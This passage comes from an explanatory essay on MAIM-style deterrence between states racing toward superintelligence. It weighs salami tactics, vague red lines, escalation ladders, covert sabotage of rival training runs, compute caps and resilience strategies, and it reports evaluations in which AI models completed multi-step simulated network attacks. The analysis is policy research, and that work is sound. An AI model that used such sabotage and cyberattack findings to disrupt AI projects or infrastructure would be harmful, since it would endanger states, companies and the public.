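| 0.2 | Saves 0.4, lets it go | Saves 8, lets it go |

If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the rival's decision depends on whether it sees the slice as part of something larger, so a clear red line could change that decision. At 20%, the rival would not act even if the other side announced a bid for superintelligence and tried to take all 40 slices at once. Deterrence would then fail because the rival cannot sabotage reliably enough, rather than because of salami tactics. With these figures, red lines matter only if sabotage has at least a 25% chance of working.

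Abecassis thinks sabotage could at most delay an AI project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what sabotage could achieve. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

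The other figures are just as open to dispute. If a state expects to lose its independence, the prize is worth far more than 40, and even a poor chance of success may justify acting. The attacker's losses from an open strike on a nuclear power could also be far more than 10. Its losses from covert sabotage might be only 2, which an expected benefit of 8 would easily justify. This fits the war games, where states sabotage each other freely because they lose little by it, even though it stops nobody.

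It would not make MAIM a strong deterrent, though. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having rivals destroy the program. If losing the program is the only penalty, the state might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats tied to recursion could push a determined state toward less dangerous methods, and protecting its project would take resources away from research.

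### The thresholds of 2026

Anthropic has set itself a threshold much like the ones states would have to watch. According to Cotra, its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, where automation plausibly explains the change. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR investigated the question, thinks it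 already had.

The investigation took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Readers cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

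This is the best evidence so far for Abecassis's objection. A company with all its own data and an evaluator with unusual access to it could not agree on when progress had crossed a numerical threshold. Foreign spies would presumably do worse, and certainly would if they relied on released models, since the acceleration is clear only when unreleased ones are included (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

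None of this amounts to a recursion, however. In METR's tests that November, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People still supply much of the judgment, so assisted research still differs from fully autonomous research, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on that difference. But a lot can happen while research is only assisted and therefore permitted. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

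The pace of progress also makes slow decisions risky. METR tracks the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by the time people take to do them. According to Newsroom America, this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer tasks in November and found some abilities still growing exponentially. At the original rate, if a government took a year to agree on a response, models would by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long as when it first became alarmed.

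AI models' cyberattack skill may already have reached the level in the MAIM paper's appendix. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. While testing a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Earlier, in spring 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete such an attack, though the network had no active defenses. If cyber skill had been a trigger for sabotage, a rival would have struggled to identify the day the line was crossed.

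In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, if states think as MAIM supposes, they were not yet visibly threatening or sabotaging AI projects, beyond imposing export controls. The lack of visible attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons and a victim of covert sabotage might not recognize it. It could also mean that governments do not yet expect superintelligence, or that they expect it but doubt they could stop it. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months.

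## Ways to answer small steps

A state whose rival advances by small steps can leave its threshold vague, so that no step is clearly safe. It can also look for responses it would be willing to use against a single step, move the threshold to something easier to see, or try to reduce its need for the deterrent threat.

### Leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM's critics demand too much precision. They see deterrence as shaping how a rival sees its risks, and an exact red line is only one way to do that. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce words such as "reasonable" without a list of everything unreasonable. Tax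 law is one of the few areas that avoid such words, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile.

They accept that a line can be too vague. If "AGI" were the trigger for a threat, a rival could not tell which actions would set it off. States should start with a loose line, such as one against intelligence recursion, and make it more precise through continuing talks. If the talks fail, mild early sabotage would show where the line is.

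Both examples work better against a sudden grab than against salami tactics. A nationwide blackout is a single large event, but the steps that make one possible are small. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organizations and kept access to some for at least five years. The vague threat may have deterred the attack, but not the preparations. A court eventually rules on what "reasonable" meant, and the next person can look up the ruling, but states have no such court.

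A vague line can still discourage slicing. Suppose the state is taking the earlier prize of 40 in twenty slices of 2. It is sure that its rival will respond at some point, but thinks each slice is equally likely to be the one that provokes the response. If the rival responds, the state loses 20. The first slice carries a 1 in 20 chance of a response, so the expected loss is 1, less than the 2 the state gains. Each slice that passes without a response leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the risk grows. At the eleventh slice the risk reaches 1 in 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and the state has no reason to continue.

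A precise line at the eleventh slice would have stopped the state at the same point, but the state could have taken every slice up to that point safely. With the vague line, it has an even chance of provoking the response before it stops. Vagueness therefore makes the early slices riskier for the state taking them, but it also leads to more conflicts.

It also works only if the state believes there is a line. Suppose the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is bluffing and will never respond. Each unanswered slice makes a bluff look more likely. The chance that the next slice will draw a response starts at 1 in 40 and never rises above 1 in 21, so the state should take all twenty slices. This is why vague lines invite the deniable probing that Schelling described, because a few small tests can show whether the threat is real. Maass therefore recommends "clear, consistent,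 and credible signaling". The talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help with that, though each clarification would also show the other state how far it could safely go.

### Small responses to small steps

In the earlier example from Maass's model, a slice of 2 wasn't worth answering, because retaliating meant losing 10 to save only 1 on average. An escalation ladder gives the rival options with smaller losses. If one of them means losing 0.5 and also works half the time, the rival loses 0.5 to save 1 on average, and should respond even if it expects no further slices.

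The state can counter by taking smaller slices, but that takes longer. If the rival would lose at least 10 by responding, and it considers each slice separately, it will tolerate slices worth up to 20, so the state can take the whole prize in two. If the rival can respond and lose only 0.5, it will tolerate slices worth no more than 1, and the state will need at least forty.

A threat to start a major war over a minor loss is hard to believe, so Maass advises governments to prepare a range of lesser punishments, such as economic measures, cyber operations or a small fait accompli of their own elsewhere. Above all he favors denial, which makes a small gain hard to seize and spares the defender a choice between war and concession. He cites NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, which he thinks works best if the troops strengthen local defenses rather than act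 only as a trip-wire. He also wants defenders to be able to detect a seizure before it becomes irreversible, and to hold states responsible for the private groups they sponsor.

According to Maass, salami tactics are hard to counter because they usually target things the defender cares too little about to protect in advance. This is less of a problem with AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing considers it a minor interest.

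Hendrycks and Khoja want states to climb the ladder gradually, so that each response conveys more alarm and more willingness to go further. They think a rival that ignored the early responses and hardened its project against attack would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. Abecassis, who doubts most of MAIM, agrees that a ladder could help a state show its determination through small steps of its own. In the MIRI research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) add that a stable ladder needs rungs close together, a shared understanding of which violations lead to which responses, and a clear way back down.

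The least risky responses make poor signals. Covert sabotage carries little risk because the attacker can deny it, but a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked. That is true if the aim is to slow the project, but sabotage can't warn a victim who doesn't notice it.

Small responses may only slow an AI project. Abecassis's account of mutual sabotage draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even military strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits that the sample is limited.

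Maass's model would give much the same result. If the response undoes half of the slices but imposes no other penalty, the state still gains 1 on average from each attempt at a slice of 2, so it will keep trying as long as an attempt costs less than 1. It will need about forty attempts instead of twenty to take everything, and by then the rival will have spent 20 on sabotage and lost the whole prize. The delay is worthwhile only if the rival can use the time, perhaps to catch up or to negotiate. To make the state stop, the rival has to add punishment, which means moving to costlier rungs.

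Sabotage could also become less effective with use. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have, according to Abecassis. Barnett and Scher wonder whether states would eventually run out of methods as their targets improved their defenses. States would then lack the milder responses that suit small steps. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers the case where AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced system there.

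The fear of a mistaken attack goes back to the first weeks of the debate. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress might lead states to attack prematurely. Mazarr repeats the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He adds that neither side could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

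Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The danger does exist without MAIM, but a policy of answering small steps requires a judgment about each one, which creates more chances to be wrong. Those mistakes would do little harm as long as both sides stayed on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

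### Earlier and more visible lines

Abecassis would rather move the line much earlier, for example to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals can see these more easily than they can judge how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing. He accepts that stopping development so early would delay some of AI's benefits.

Moving the red line earlier makes crossings easier to detect but makes a threat to attack less believable, because a new data center is much less alarming than an intelligence recursion and has many innocent uses. An agreement could help, because a rival can infer more about a state's intentions from a broken promise than from an ordinary building project. The rival would then have more reason to expect further slices and to respond to the first.

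*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Countries would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would approve and monitor anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and their own spies. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting a project.

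A limit on the number of operations is harder to erode in small steps than a ban on recursion. A state could still exceed the limit slightly, but the coalition would set it well below the point where it expected danger, so going 10 percent over would gain the state little.

The bigger problem is that the limit stays fixed while algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that uses the paper's framework, the method separates the effect of better software from that of more computing power by comparing the growth in models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. The table shows what the two rates would mean for a model that takes 10²⁶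 operations to train today, a hundred times the proposed limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the model fits under the limit | Yearly cut in the limit needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 67% |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 83% |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years' progress at the slower rate.

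A limit on chips would probably also slow the search for better algorithms, without ending it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that deterrence in general could slow AI development for a while, but could not hold it back permanently once developers no longer needed large data centers.

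One way to keep up with better algorithms is to lower the limit over time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency do this. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that could also change its limits, but they don't rely on this because a limit that kept falling would eventually reach ordinary consumer computers. They doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

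Countries would instead ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

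A research ban brings back the problem that the limit on computing was meant to solve, because research has no unit like the arithmetic operation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves open where the ban's boundaries should lie. A method that makes a permitted medical system cheaper to train may also help a forbidden general one, so a state could approach the boundary one modest improvement at a time. Tracking human experts will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research.

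States may not accept the inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see too many of a country's secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. That could help rivals monitor each other's weapons, but it would not limit civilian progress toward superintelligence.

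Even a well-monitored limit must leave time to respond if a state openly abandons it. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip factories to gain time, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that keeps existing chips so people can continue using today's AI. They acknowledge that a country with chips could try to build superintelligence quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more.

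### Relying less on the threat

Mazarr agrees with the salami-slicing critics that superintelligence will probably emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", but he finds this reassuring. He expects progress to be uneven across fields and many advances to take years to become working products. If so, no single step would let one country dominate the others, and no country would need to start a war to stop a rival from taking the next step.

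Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI facilities, infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr thinks nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM is mistaken to rely on threatening to strike first.

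In Maass's model, the strategy reduces what a state would lose by letting slices go. The earlier examples assumed that twenty slices added up to a prize of 40. If a state could lose all twenty and still defend itself, the prize would be smaller, and the state could reasonably ignore the early slices.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon, whose model of gradual concessions appeared earlier, gives a reason to think the prize is smaller. He doubts that advanced AI could make a disarming strike on a nuclear power reliable. The attacker couldn't test it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines unpredictably and disconnect vital systems from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass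 destruction.

Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND commentary, has since helped develop a strategy similar to Mazarr's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not to win the race or slow it down. In a July 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson adds that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could later overtake the winners if they withstand its disruptions better.

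This kind of strategy depends on knowing what rivals can do, which is the subject of *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The report recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release. When Remler wrote the report, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. The report also recommends that the Energy Department run classified tests of the models' military, cyber and biological abilities. Its other recommendations cover security alerts, testing guidelines for cloud providers, monthly meetings with allies and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. Despite its title, it does not propose any triggers for sabotage.

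Remler also argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, rather than by how far they trail American ones. This would help against salami tactics. A model that is slightly better than the last one and still six months behind its American competitors gives nobody a reason to worry, but testing every model against the same fixed threshold would show how far the small improvements had added up. However, the public assessments would start only when a model was released, so they could miss progress a company kept to itself.

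The main objection to relying on resilience is that it could frighten the other side. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, which would make it harder for China to see what the United States was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic. A state that saw itself losing its last chance to stop a rival might attack, despite any promises the two had made.

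Resilience also has to work against weapons that do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues think some AI-enabled technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will be much easier to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it for a time.

Mazarr concedes that his argument would weaken if a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence made one side fear strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the intelligence recursion is such a threshold. If they are right, a state that had tolerated the earlier small steps might not survive the next, much larger one.
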